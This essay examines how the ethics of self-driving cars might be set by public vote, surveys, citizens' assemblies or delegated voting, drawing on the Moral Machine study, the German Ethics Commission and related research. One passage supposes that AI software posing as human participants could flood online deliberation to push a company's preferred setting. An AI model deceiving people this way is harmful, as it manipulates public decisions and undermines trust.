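- **More agreement.** He says there is evidence that some moral disagreements come from differing emotional reactions, which matter less once people notice them.
- **More acceptance.** People who helped to reach a conclusion may feel that it is partly theirs, even if they began by opposing it.

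The second benefit seems doubtful for anyone outside the assembly. It might have a hundred members, and they would still be deciding for the rest of the country. The assembly could instead draft and explain the options, and everyone could then vote. This would keep some of the discussion that Farmer wants and give Carla a say even if she isn't a member.

Farmer also exaggerates how much moral agreement a common rule needs. A utilitarian may want cars to slow down near schools because it prevents the most harm, and someone who believes in a strict duty of care may want the same because children are easily hurt. They can vote for the same speed without agreeing on why. Asking people to choose an ethical theory would force the conflict Farmer fears, which is a good reason to ask them about driving instead.

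The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) raises a worry like Bracanović's about mandatory settings. In its example, a driver on a hillside road comes upon several children playing and can either go over the cliff or risk killing them. In an automated car, a programmer or a learning system has to make that decision, and the Commission warned of a paternalistic state prescribing the correct choice.

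Voting doesn't fully answer this objection, since a driver who lost the vote still didn't choose to go over the cliff. But refusing to make a rule doesn't give the choice back to the driver, because the car will still do something.

### Whose life counts for more

Voting on which people to save has drawn some of the fiercest criticism. In a comment on the Moral Machine study, Nagler and Helbing say a poll is certainly not an appropriate way to decide whether to favor children over the elderly, women over men, or athletes over overweight people. They acknowledge that the researchers warned against blindly following majorities, but fear that politicians will feel pressure to do so anyway. In their view, this would abandon the principle of equality on which many constitutions rest, and could lead to a kind of digital feudalism.

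They also argue, on practical grounds, that if cars protected some people more than others, the favored group would have less reason to care about making the roads safer for everyone. This seems plausible, especially if the favored group also wrote the rules.

Nagler and Helbing propose giving everyone the same weight and deciding at random. But equal weight doesn't require a random choice. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five, and everyone it hits will die. A coin toss gives each of the six an even chance of survival and kills three people on average. Saving the group kills one person and still counts everyone equally, since the only reason to favor the group is that it has more people. Paulo and colleagues make a similar point about the number of deaths when they doubt that people who say they want equality really want random choice.

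Germany's Ethics Commission, whose 14 members included a former constitutional judge, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, strictly prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It had more difficulty with whether the number of victims should count. In the same rule, it forbade offsetting victims against one another but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

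A 2006 judgment on Germany's Aviation Security Act helps explain how both could be true. The Act would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, but the Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The Commission thought a programmer's position was different, since nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. A rule that minimized casualties could be acceptable if it reduced every road user's risk equally. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which may harm a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be.

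Suppose that six people will face the dilemma above, and each is equally likely to be the one standing alone. Each has a 5 in 6 chance of dying if the car always hits the group, but only a 1 in 6 chance if it always saves the group. All six therefore have good reason to agree in advance to saving the group. But if Carla always walks alone and the others always walk together, saving the group raises her chance of dying from zero to 100 percent. She has no reason to agree, so the Commission's condition is not met. Real streets fall between these two cases, because some people walk alone more often than others.

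The Commission refused to infer from the vaccination argument that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might differ if several people were already in immediate danger, when losing as few lives as possible would seem reasonable. Its members couldn't agree on this and recommended further study.

German law now includes the ban on discrimination. The federal government's bill on autonomous driving (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021) requires a car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, it must consider what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives by personal features. The bill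 became law in July 2021, and Hölzer lists the same conditions as part of the Act.

None of these clauses mentions how many people are on each side. The requirement to reduce harm might support saving the larger group, but the Commission's objection to offsetting victims weighs against it. Germany could not lawfully hold a vote on favoring the young, but it is much less clear whether it could hold one on saving the larger group.

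### Setting the limits before the vote

A city could write such limits into the ballot. Suppose engineers propose four settings for its self-driving cars. The table gives invented results for each. Before the vote, the city has adopted two limits. The cars may not treat people differently because of personal features, and they may not impose a yearly risk of death above 4 in 100,000 on anyone.

| Setting | Average delay per trip | Highest yearly risk for anyone, per 100,000 | Uses personal features? |
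|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 6 | No |
| B | 1 minute | 3 | Yes, leaves older pedestrians less room |
| C | 1 minute | 4 | No |
| D | 3 minutes | 2 | No |

The limits rule out A and B, even if most voters would have preferred them. The public then chooses between C and D by deciding whether two more minutes per trip are worth a lower risk for the people in most danger. That question is a good subject for a vote because no expert has special authority over it and neither answer denies anyone's equality.

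It's better for the city to remove unlawful options before the vote than to hold an open vote and let a court strike down an unlawful result. If a court did that, the runner-up might win by default, even though voters had never seriously considered it.

A ban on using personal features needs careful wording, because cars can treat people unequally even when no rule requires it. Hölzer explains that sensors have more trouble detecting small children, and that software may recognize some groups poorly if they rarely appear in its training data. Engineers have to test the car separately for people of different sizes and skin tones to find these failures. The ban should allow such tests while preventing the car from being programmed to value some people over others.

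Rahwan wants society to identify the fundamental rights that AI must respect, but in practice some institution has to write them down. In Germany, a minister appointed the experts, parliament passed the law, and the Constitutional Court can overturn a law that violates basic rights. Other countries could use their own constitutions and the human rights treaties they have signed. But Hölzer notes that countries that ratify the same treaty may not interpret or apply it properly.

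Letting the public's representatives restrict the public is less circular than it may seem when the restriction comes from a constitution. A constitution usually takes more than a simple majority to change, and its drafters write general rights without knowing which side of a particular dispute those rights will help. An ordinary law gives weaker protection, because the next majority can repeal it. The limit of 4 in 100,000 is a bigger problem, because no constitution contains a number like that. A legislature would have to choose it or hold an earlier vote on it, whereas equality law already supports a ban on discrimination.

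Harris would limit the public's choices much more, by having existing criminal law settle these questions. He cites the English case of two shipwrecked sailors who were convicted of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy to survive. Paulo and colleagues answer that voters and legislatures can change ordinary law as long as they respect constitutional rights. They add that German law may excuse someone who kills an innocent person to survive, although the act remains illegal. Regulators also have years to think about a rule, which the sailors did not have.

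The organizer must settle more than rights beforehand. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) point out in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that someone has to decide who takes part, how to measure their views, and how to combine them. In the city's case, this includes whether children and commuters from the next town can vote. They conclude that counting opinions can't replace moral reasoning and only moves it somewhere else, often out of sight. They are right, and the organizer should at least publish these decisions and the reasons for them before the vote.

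### Protecting the worst-off person

Derek Leben would not use a vote. His *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) bases the car's decisions on what self-interested people would agree to if they bargained fairly. It borrows John Rawls's idea of a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own position in society. When choosing rules for a crash, they would not know whether they were the passenger or the pedestrian. Leben follows Rawls in assuming that people behind the veil would choose by maximin, which means making the worst outcome as good as possible.

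Here is a simple example with two people and two options:

| | Passenger's chance of survival | Pedestrian's chance of survival | Sum | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Option 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The sum of the survival chances is the average number of survivors, so a car that tried to save as many lives as possible would take option 1. Leben's algorithm instead compares the lowest chance of survival under each option, which is 0.2 for option 1 and 0.5 for option 2, and takes option 2 because its lowest chance is higher.

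If the lowest chances are equal, the algorithm sets them aside and compares the next lowest. For example, it would pick chances of 0.2 and 0.9 over chances of 0.2 and 0.6. If every comparison is a tie, it chooses at random.

Leben's algorithm is easy to run once the car has the survival chances, and it protects people whom a majority might neglect. But it can have alarming results. In an example from *How to Build a Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a car can brake and hit four pedestrians, giving each a 0.05 chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, giving its passenger a 0.01 chance. Anyone the car doesn't endanger has a 0.99 chance. The algorithm brakes because the lowest chance of survival is then 0.05 rather than 0.01. On average, about 3.8 people die if the car brakes, and about 1.0 if it swerves. If we swap the 0.05 and the 0.01, the algorithm swerves. A car probably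 can't estimate survival chances accurately enough to justify risking four lives over a difference of 0.04.

The rule may also reward vulnerability. A motorcyclist without a helmet is less likely to survive a crash, so the car may protect that rider at the expense of one who wears a helmet. Defenders of the rule can reply that dilemmas are rare and a helmet is useful in every other crash. This probably keeps most people wearing helmets, but it doesn't make the result any fairer to the rider who took precautions.

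People behind the veil might not choose maximin anyway. If you had an equal chance of being the passenger or the pedestrian in the table, option 1 would give you a 55% chance of survival and option 2 only 50%. Someone who only wanted to survive would choose option 1. You would prefer option 2 only if you cared about more than your overall chance, perhaps because you thought it unfair for one person to bear so much more of the danger.

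Leben's *Ethics for Robots* makes a deeper argument against relying on public opinion. It argues that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation between self-interested creatures, that human moral psychology evolved to solve the same problem, and that engineers should therefore work on the problem itself instead of copying the psychology. If Leben is right, a poll records judgments produced by a psychology that evolved long ago and solves the problem imperfectly.

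But people still disagree about the best solution, and Leben's answer depends on a disputed assumption about how cautious people would be. His rule would be a good option on a ballot, alongside one that maximizes the number of survivors. Voters could also choose a compromise, since a planner like the one by Geisslinger and colleagues can give extra weight to the worst-off person without giving them absolute priority.

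### Public opinion as one input

Another approach takes the public's answers seriously without treating them as final. Rawls used the term reflective equilibrium for comparing your judgments about particular cases with your general principles and revising both until they fit together. You might believe that a car should always save the larger group, then come across a case where doing so seems monstrous. You would have to change the principle or decide that your reaction was mistaken.

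Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane adapted this method for public policy and called it collective reflective equilibrium in practice. As Hölzer describes it, researchers survey the public's judgments and "launder" them by screening out answers that reflect bias or a badly designed question. Philosophers supply the ethical theories that still seem plausible after decades of criticism. A policy has more support the better it fits both the laundered judgments and the theories.

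Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, apply the method to crashes and add human rights as a tie-breaker. For example, both surveys and ethical theories conflict on whether age should matter. Moral Machine participants strongly preferred saving the young, but in a survey by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that offered the option of treating all ages equally, 61.1% chose it. A utilitarian may favor younger people because they have more years to live, while a follower of Kant would refuse to distinguish by personal features. Human rights law forbids age discrimination in most jurisdictions, so Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that cars should ignore age.

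Both this method and its conclusion are reasonable, and the method avoids letting one badly worded survey decide who lives. But Hölzer objects that the book doesn't explain how to balance public opinion against theory when they conflict. Rights may also rule out some policies without showing which of the several remaining ones to choose. And a strict tie-breaker would protect people less than a limit fixed in advance, because it wouldn't apply if most voters and the leading theories agreed on favoring the young.

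Reflective equilibrium gives a lot of power to the people who carry it out, because they decide which survey answers to discard as biased and which moral theories to take seriously. Two honest teams could reach different results from the same survey. An election has clearer rules, and anyone can check the count. Reflective equilibrium would probably be more useful for preparing the ballot than for replacing the vote, since it can expose loaded questions and options that no serious theory supports.

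Such a ballot could include a question that the Ethics Commission couldn't settle, whether a car should save the larger group. Paulo and Kirchmair say that most people think it should, and call this perhaps their book's most important finding. They report that 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's survey wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment instead. Hölzer looked at the survey's supplementary data and thinks they reversed the figures, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and only 17.9% choosing to save more lives. In another of Bigman and Gray's surveys, which worded the equal-treatment option differently, Paulo and colleagues put support for saving more lives at 60%.

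## Collecting the public's answers

The Moral Machine, an MIT website that asks people to judge crash dilemmas, is the largest attempt so far to find out what the public wants from self-driving cars. People made almost 40 million decisions on it between June 2016 and December 2017, and researchers have used the data to train voter models. Anyone planning a public vote can learn from how the website worked and from the arguments that followed.

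### How the Moral Machine worked

In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), each visitor saw a picture of a self-driving car that was about to crash and had to choose one of two outcomes. The question was always "What should the self-driving car do?" In one example, the brakes have failed, and the car can either stay on course and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

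Each session contained 13 dilemmas, with one to five characters on each side. The characters came from a cast of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Two dilemmas tested each of six features: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The thirteenth was completely random. The software also randomly varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This produced about 26 million possible dilemmas.

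To separate the effects of the nine features, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each. For age, this is how much more often users spared young characters than elderly ones, averaged over everything else that varied. If users judge 1,000 dilemmas with a young group on one side and an elderly group on the other, and spare the young in 745, the AMCE is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, the value the researchers found. Because the software set the other features at random, the young characters were jaywalking about as often as the elderly ones, so jaywalking can't explain the difference.

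The AMCE is a good way to compare features, but it doesn't tell an organizer how many people hold a view. Three very different groups of voters could produce the same 0.49:

| Invented group of voters | Dilemmas in which the young survive | AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans toward the young, but other features sometimes matter more | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| 49% always save the young, and 51% ignore age | 74.5% | 0.49 |
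| 74.5% always save the young, and 25.5% always save the elderly | 74.5% | 0.49 |

In the second group, most voters think age shouldn't matter and would reject a rule favoring the young. Using these averages to assess AI has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how close their nine AMCEs are to the human ones. A model could match the human averages and still favor a policy that most of those people would vote against.

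### What its users preferred

Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They also tended to spare people who were crossing legally. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status, and hardly distinguished between pedestrians and passengers.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents, and found three clusters with similar preferences:

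- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** Countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some places with French influence.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern users showed a strong preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Some national estimates rest on little data, since countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents. If 101 people each finished one session, they judged about 200 dilemmas designed to test age.

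Users in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and users in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to save high-status characters. If the software simply copied local opinion, a very unequal country might end up with cars that protect the rich, which is one more reason to set limits before a vote.

The public also gave some answers that no government should follow. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, complained that people had put dogs ahead of criminals. But users could do so only because the researchers had included criminals among the characters. An organizer can leave out characters that a car could neither recognize nor legally treat differently.

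### Who answered

Anyone with an internet connection could use the Moral Machine, so its sample consists of people who heard about it and wanted to try it. About 586,000 of the 2.3 million users gave details about themselves, and only 27% of these were women. Most users were men, had been to college, and were in their 20s or 30s.

Awad and colleagues say that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word, and that the sample arguably resembles the tech-savvy people who will adopt self-driving cars first. That resemblance might reassure a carmaker, but it is a poor reason to use the sample for a public vote, because pedestrians who may never ride in such a car also bear the risk.

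The large number of users doesn't solve this problem. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 2.3 million people the margin falls below 0.1 points, but if support for saving the young is 10 points higher among the website's visitors than among everyone else, the result will still be 10 points too high.

Researchers can partly correct for a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. Suppose 27 women and 73 men answer a survey, and 80% of the women and 60% of the men want cars to slow down near schools. The raw result is 65.4% in favor. If women make up half the population, researchers can count each woman's answer as 1.85 votes and each man's as 0.68, which raises the result to 70%.

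Awad and colleagues reweighted their American users in this way to match census data on gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the preference between passengers and pedestrians, which matters most for everyday driving. Weighting also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. For example, a 70-year-old woman who enjoys moral dilemmas on the internet may not think like other women her age.

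At the other extreme, *The Ethical Decision Head* trained its driving software on the preferences of two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethics. The paper warns that the raters' quirks could have affected the results. Two raters are enough for a prototype, but a city would need to invite residents at random and pay them for their time, so that it also heard from people with no interest in self-driving cars.

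### Adding an option to treat people equally

Moral Machine users who thought that cars should ignore gender had no option to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They analyzed answers from 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, sampled to roughly match each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

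The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results, with 87.7% of participants saving the women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. In a later study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considered only the situation, such as the number of people on each side, over one that also considered age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine a website that forced people to choose between Black and white victims. The results might reveal racial bias, but they wouldn't show that anyone wanted racist cars.

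Awad, Dsouza and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature*, noting that equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer. This suggests that Paulo and Kirchmair, not Hölzer, were right about the disputed 81.6%.

The reply makes three main points:

- **Users could ignore a feature.** Someone who thought age was irrelevant could have decided on other grounds. If millions had done this, the preference for the young would have disappeared.
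- **The wording favored equality.** The first two options mentioned killing, but "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" did not. The same policy would sound worse as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately.
- **Other data showed similar preferences.** After their 13 dilemmas, 585,531 users adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, and could choose equality by placing a slider in the middle. They still favored the young, larger groups and people crossing legally. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equality.

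Bigman and Gray's own data support the point about wording. In a second study, they described the third option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality then fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, although 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

The sliders are less convincing. Each one started at a position estimated from the user's forced choices, which may have influenced where the user left it, and the users were the same self-selected group as before. Even so, the slider answers clearly conflicted with the forced choices on one point. Users had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas, but they used the sliders to say that status shouldn't matter.

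"Equal treatment" is also too vague to program. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car could ignore personal features by staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim. They asked 102 people about dilemmas involving age, gender and status, each time offering one of these rules as the third option. People chose staying on course 76% of the time when it was offered, random choice 67% and alternation 61%.

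Once the researchers spelled out what equal treatment would involve, most people no longer wanted it for age:

| Wording of the third option | Share who chose it for age |
|---|---|
| Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random, or alternate (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman) | 41.2% |

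The three samples differed, so wording may not explain the whole drop. But an organizer could get a majority for or against saving the young by choosing which wording in the table to use. The result for gender was much more stable, since about 90% of people chose to ignore gender even when they saw a specific rule.

The choice of rule can also affect how many people die. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the mother if it swerves one way, and only the child if it swerves the other. Staying on course ignores age but kills both. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suggest combining rules, so that the car first excludes the path that kills two people and then chooses randomly between the others. A voter who ticked "treat everyone equally" might never have considered such a case.

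Organizers could look for such problems before a vote by offering more options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes two experiments in which people judged the same dilemmas, once with two responses and once with four that included compromises. If a majority for one option disappears when a compromise is available, organizers should put the compromise on the ballot.

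### Are the dilemmas too unrealistic?

Moral Machine users knew exactly who was in the road and who would die. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. They also left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely, because almost everyone would have chosen it.

Roff's objection to trolley problems, that real cars make a long series of uncertain choices, therefore applies to the website too. She adds that surveys only show what people think, which may be quite different from what morality requires. A vote can still be a fair way to settle a disagreement, for the reasons given in the previous section, but voters should decide about things cars actually do.

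The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich would ask about ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility or turning left across oncoming traffic. He also thinks that trolley cases treat a political problem as a moral one. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez develop this idea. They distinguish the moral question "What shall I do?", which a driver faces in an emergency, from the political question "What shall we do?", which people face as a community when they choose the software for every car in a city.

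The survey question "What should the self-driving car do?" could be about the right action or the rule a government should impose. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people can answer the two very differently. A city that plans to make a rule should ask people which rule they want.

David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, goes further than Himmelreich. According to *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, an August 2026 article on the French car site Caradisiac, he calls the trolley problem a myth because a self-driving car should in theory never get into a situation where it can't prevent the crash. The site responds with a skeptical "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

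Twohig may well be right that a careful car would almost never face a dilemma, but it seems one could still happen. A car traveling at 50 km/h needs about 12 meters to stop, even if it reacts instantly and brakes hard. If a child runs out from behind a van 8 meters ahead, the car can't stop in time unless it is going about 40 km/h or less. The car could avoid such crashes by slowing down for every parked van, but trips would take longer. So his approach avoids the rare decision about whom to hit by requiring a decision about how fast to drive, which comes up much more often.

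Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, answer seven common criticisms of their approach. Those that bear most directly on realism are:

| Criticism | Their response |
|---|---|
| Real crashes are more complicated. | Simple cases isolate general principles, while detailed cases support only narrow conclusions. |
| Such dilemmas hardly ever happen. | A single one could damage public trust, and everyday driving involves similar trade-offs. |
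| People don't act as they say they would. | Cars needn't copy drivers' reflexes, so what people think best on reflection is what matters. |

The response about reflexes is persuasive, because people don't want a car to imitate a panicking driver, and survey respondents can take time to think about what they would want. The response about simplicity is only partly right. Removing details helps researchers find out whether people care about numbers or age, but the Moral Machine also removed uncertainty, and people may reason differently about a small chance of injury than about certain death.

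Other critics worried that dilemmas would frighten people away from self-driving cars. The researchers tested this and found no evidence that seeing the dilemmas worsened people's attitudes toward the cars. They answered the complaint that it was too early for regulation by saying that collecting preferences would take years, so it made sense to start. That complaint is much weaker now that thousands of robotaxis are on the road.

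The researchers largely accept the criticism that ordinary people know too little to decide. They write that ethical trade-offs should be settled by experts, not "resolved by referendum", but that experts should know what the public thinks and might use its preferences to break ties.

### People who change their answers

Even a well-written question is of limited use if people would answer it differently a week later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked participants to judge the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, 6 to 8 days apart. In these dilemmas, as in the trolley problem, someone can harm a few people to save others. From 8 to 20% of participants switched between saying the person should do this and saying the person should not.

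This doesn't seem to be peculiar to trolley problems. In a blog post about the study, *How Stable are Moral Judgments* (2022), the researchers say that sacrificial dilemmas did not stand out when compared with other moral questions. Rehren found much the same in an earlier study, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, and couldn't easily explain the switches by people changing their minds.

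The most detailed evidence comes from kidney allocation rather than driving. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The larger of the two studies analyzed answers from 52 people.

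When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, they gave a different answer 12 to 14% of the time. Someone tossing a coin would have done so about 40% of the time, so these answers were far from random. But only 5 of the 52 people were consistent on all six pairs.

People seem to have wavered because the decision was close, not because they were careless. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They were also less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by the priorities the researchers inferred from their other choices.

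Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to the same case 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer facts about the patients. Others varied with no clear pattern.

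A voter has a good claim to have her later answer counted if she changed her mind after thinking harder about cyclists, but not if she answered differently because she was tired. The choices alone won't always show which happened, so the survey should also ask people why they changed their answers.

How much this matters for a vote depends on whether the changes go equally in both directions. Suppose 60% of voters really prefer wide passing, and everyone has a 15% chance of giving the wrong answer on the day. Wide passing will get about 57%, so it still wins. But suppose instead that 55% prefer wide passing, and a confusing ballot leads 15% of those voters to vote for close passing while nobody makes the opposite mistake. Wide passing then gets about 47% and loses.

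The way a question is asked can produce one-sided errors like this. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with a total of 719 participants. People's views about which of two actions was more moral could reverse depending on how the researchers had them judge the actions, even when the methods should have been equivalent. Repeating the same question a week later wouldn't reveal this problem, because voters could answer a misleading question consistently. The organizer has to ask the question in more than one way.

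### Asking about everyday risk

*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, by Awad and colleagues, describes a "statistical trolley problem" that arises in everyday driving. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths, of 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Two programs would each reduce the total to 20. Program A would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and program B would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists.

Under program A, deaths fall by 81% for passengers and 75% for cyclists. Under program B, they fall by 99% for passengers but only 5% for cyclists, who would get almost none of the benefit. A dilemma with one passenger and one cyclist can't raise this issue, because it doesn't show who was in danger before the new technology. The researchers agree that data from their dilemmas don't solve the statistical problem, but they call the data a useful starting point.

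Questions about risk can also supply numbers that engineers need, such as the size of w₂ (the weight on inequality) relative to w₁ (the weight on average risk) in the earlier example of passing a cyclist. If the invented risks in that example were chances of serious injury, and a city's cars passed cyclists 10 million times a year, passing close would injure 60 cyclists, 10 oncoming drivers and 10 passengers. Voters could then answer questions like these:

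| | Option A: cyclists, drivers, passengers injured | Option B: cyclists, drivers, passengers injured | Choosing B implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 60, 10, 10 | 20, 40, 40 | w₂ is more than a third of w₁ |
| Question 2 | 60, 10, 10 | 50, 30, 30 | w₂ is more than half of w₁ |

In question 1, option B causes 20 more injuries in total than option A but divides them more evenly. In question 2, option B causes 30 more and reduces inequality by the same amount. A voter who chooses B in the first question and A in the second accepts 20 extra injuries for a more even split but not 30, so her w₂ lies between a third and a half of w₁. The organizer could narrow this range with a few more questions.

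This works only if the formula describes what the voter cares about. She may have chosen B to protect cyclists in particular rather than because she dislikes inequality. The organizer could check by adding a question in which passengers bear most of the risk. If she no longer cares about an even split, the formula is wrong for her.

People also reason inconsistently about probabilities, as Roff points out with the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Giving each prize a fixed value and multiplying it by its probability cannot explain both choices.

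Voters might similarly overvalue a setting described as eliminating a risk. Expressing risks as yearly injuries in the city, as in the table, should make them easier to picture than "6 in a million". Some voters will still answer inconsistently, so the organizer should test several versions.

### Small groups

A survey participant may spend ten seconds on a question that needs an hour of thought. The organizer could instead hold a citizens' assembly of the kind Farmer proposes, in which a hundred residents question engineers and discuss the options over several weekends. Researchers in Britain used a deliberative approach to self-driving cars in 2026.

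Discussion is particularly useful where surveys are weak. Someone who wants the car to treat everyone equally can ask what it would do about the mother and child, and then change their answer. Residents can also object to the options, perhaps because nobody has considered people in wheelchairs.

But a group of a hundred is too small to measure public opinion precisely. Even with a perfectly random sample, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 55–45 result is weak evidence of which side the whole city would support. Members also influence one another, so one confident speaker could move 20 votes, and a group with a different speaker might reach the opposite conclusion. The organizer could run several groups separately to see whether they agree.

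Holding the discussions online would be cheaper but could let software pose as human participants. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI teammates had to decide whether a car should swerve to save ten pedestrians, sacrificing its passenger, stay on course, or choose at random. If someone's way of talking no longer reveals whether they are human, an organizer would have to verify participants' identities to stop a company from filling the discussion with software that argues for its preferred setting.

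### A survey worth acting on

Suppose a city wants to choose how its self-driving cars divide everyday risk. It has already ruled out unlawful options, and engineers have estimated the effects of the rest. The city could invite residents at random until it had 2,000 participants, and pay them for taking part. It would need to make an extra effort to reach people who walk, cycle, use wheelchairs or have no internet connection. Even Bigman and Gray, who tried to match the population, had only 328 Americans older than 58 in one sample when they needed 467.

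Before printing the questionnaire, the city would hold a few small discussion groups to find confusing questions and missing options. Participants would then get a short briefing, checked by people who disagree about the policy, and at least a week to think. Most questions would concern ordinary driving, for example:

*Which rule should the city require of every self-driving car?*

- *Trips take 1 minute longer on average. Each year, 30 pedestrians and cyclists and 10 passengers are seriously injured.*
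- *Trips take 3 minutes longer on average. Each year, 15 pedestrians and cyclists and 10 passengers are seriously injured.*
- *Either rule is acceptable to me.*

If the city also wanted to ask about crash dilemmas, it would describe exactly what the car would do under each option, including any option that treated people equally. It would ask about the number of people in danger but not about their age, gender or status.

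A random half of the participants would see the questions reworded and in a different order. Two weeks later, everyone would answer a few of the questions again and explain any changes in their answers. The city would publish all the questions and anonymous answers so that anyone could check the weighting.

The city should also announce in advance what it will do if the results conflict. If 58% of one half and 56% of the other choose the slower rule, the city has good evidence of what residents want. If the slower rule gets 58% with one wording and 44% with the other, the city should find out why the wording changed people's answers and ask again, rather than pick the result it prefers.

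## Handing your vote to another person

Even a good briefing won't help residents who don't read it. Someone who cares about cyclists but doesn't want to spend a weekend comparing passing distances could use liquid democracy to give their vote to a person who has already compared them.

Nobody seems to have proposed liquid democracy for setting the ethics of self-driving cars. Rahwan doesn't mention delegated voting in his paper on society-in-the-loop, and research on liquid democracy mostly concerns political parties, legislatures and online organizations. The scheme below combines liquid democracy with society-in-the-loop.

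### How it would work for cars

In 1884 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, suggested that parliamentary candidates could pass votes to one another, and *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021) counts him among the forerunners of liquid democracy. In 1969 James C. Miller imagined citizens voting on every issue from a computer at home, or giving their vote to someone else on some or all issues. As Green-Armytage recounts, the economist Martin Shubik expected something similar within 10 to 20 years, but worried that politics would move too fast for people to think, so he wanted the public to vote twice in any referendum, at least six weeks apart.

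A city could give every adult resident one account, whether or not they own a car. It would rule out unlawful settings, then sort the remaining questions into topics, such as how much room cars leave for pedestrians and how they behave around cyclists. On each topic, a resident could vote, name a delegate, or do neither.

Carla, who walks to work, votes directly on room for pedestrians because she has strong views about it. On cyclists, she gives her vote to Dev, a friend who cycles to work. Dev finds the injury figures hard to judge, so he passes both votes to Elena, a road-safety engineer. Elena then casts her own vote on cyclists as well as Dev's and Carla's. If Carla learns that Elena plans to vote to let cars pass cyclists closely, Carla can vote directly or choose someone else, and Elena's total drops from three to two.

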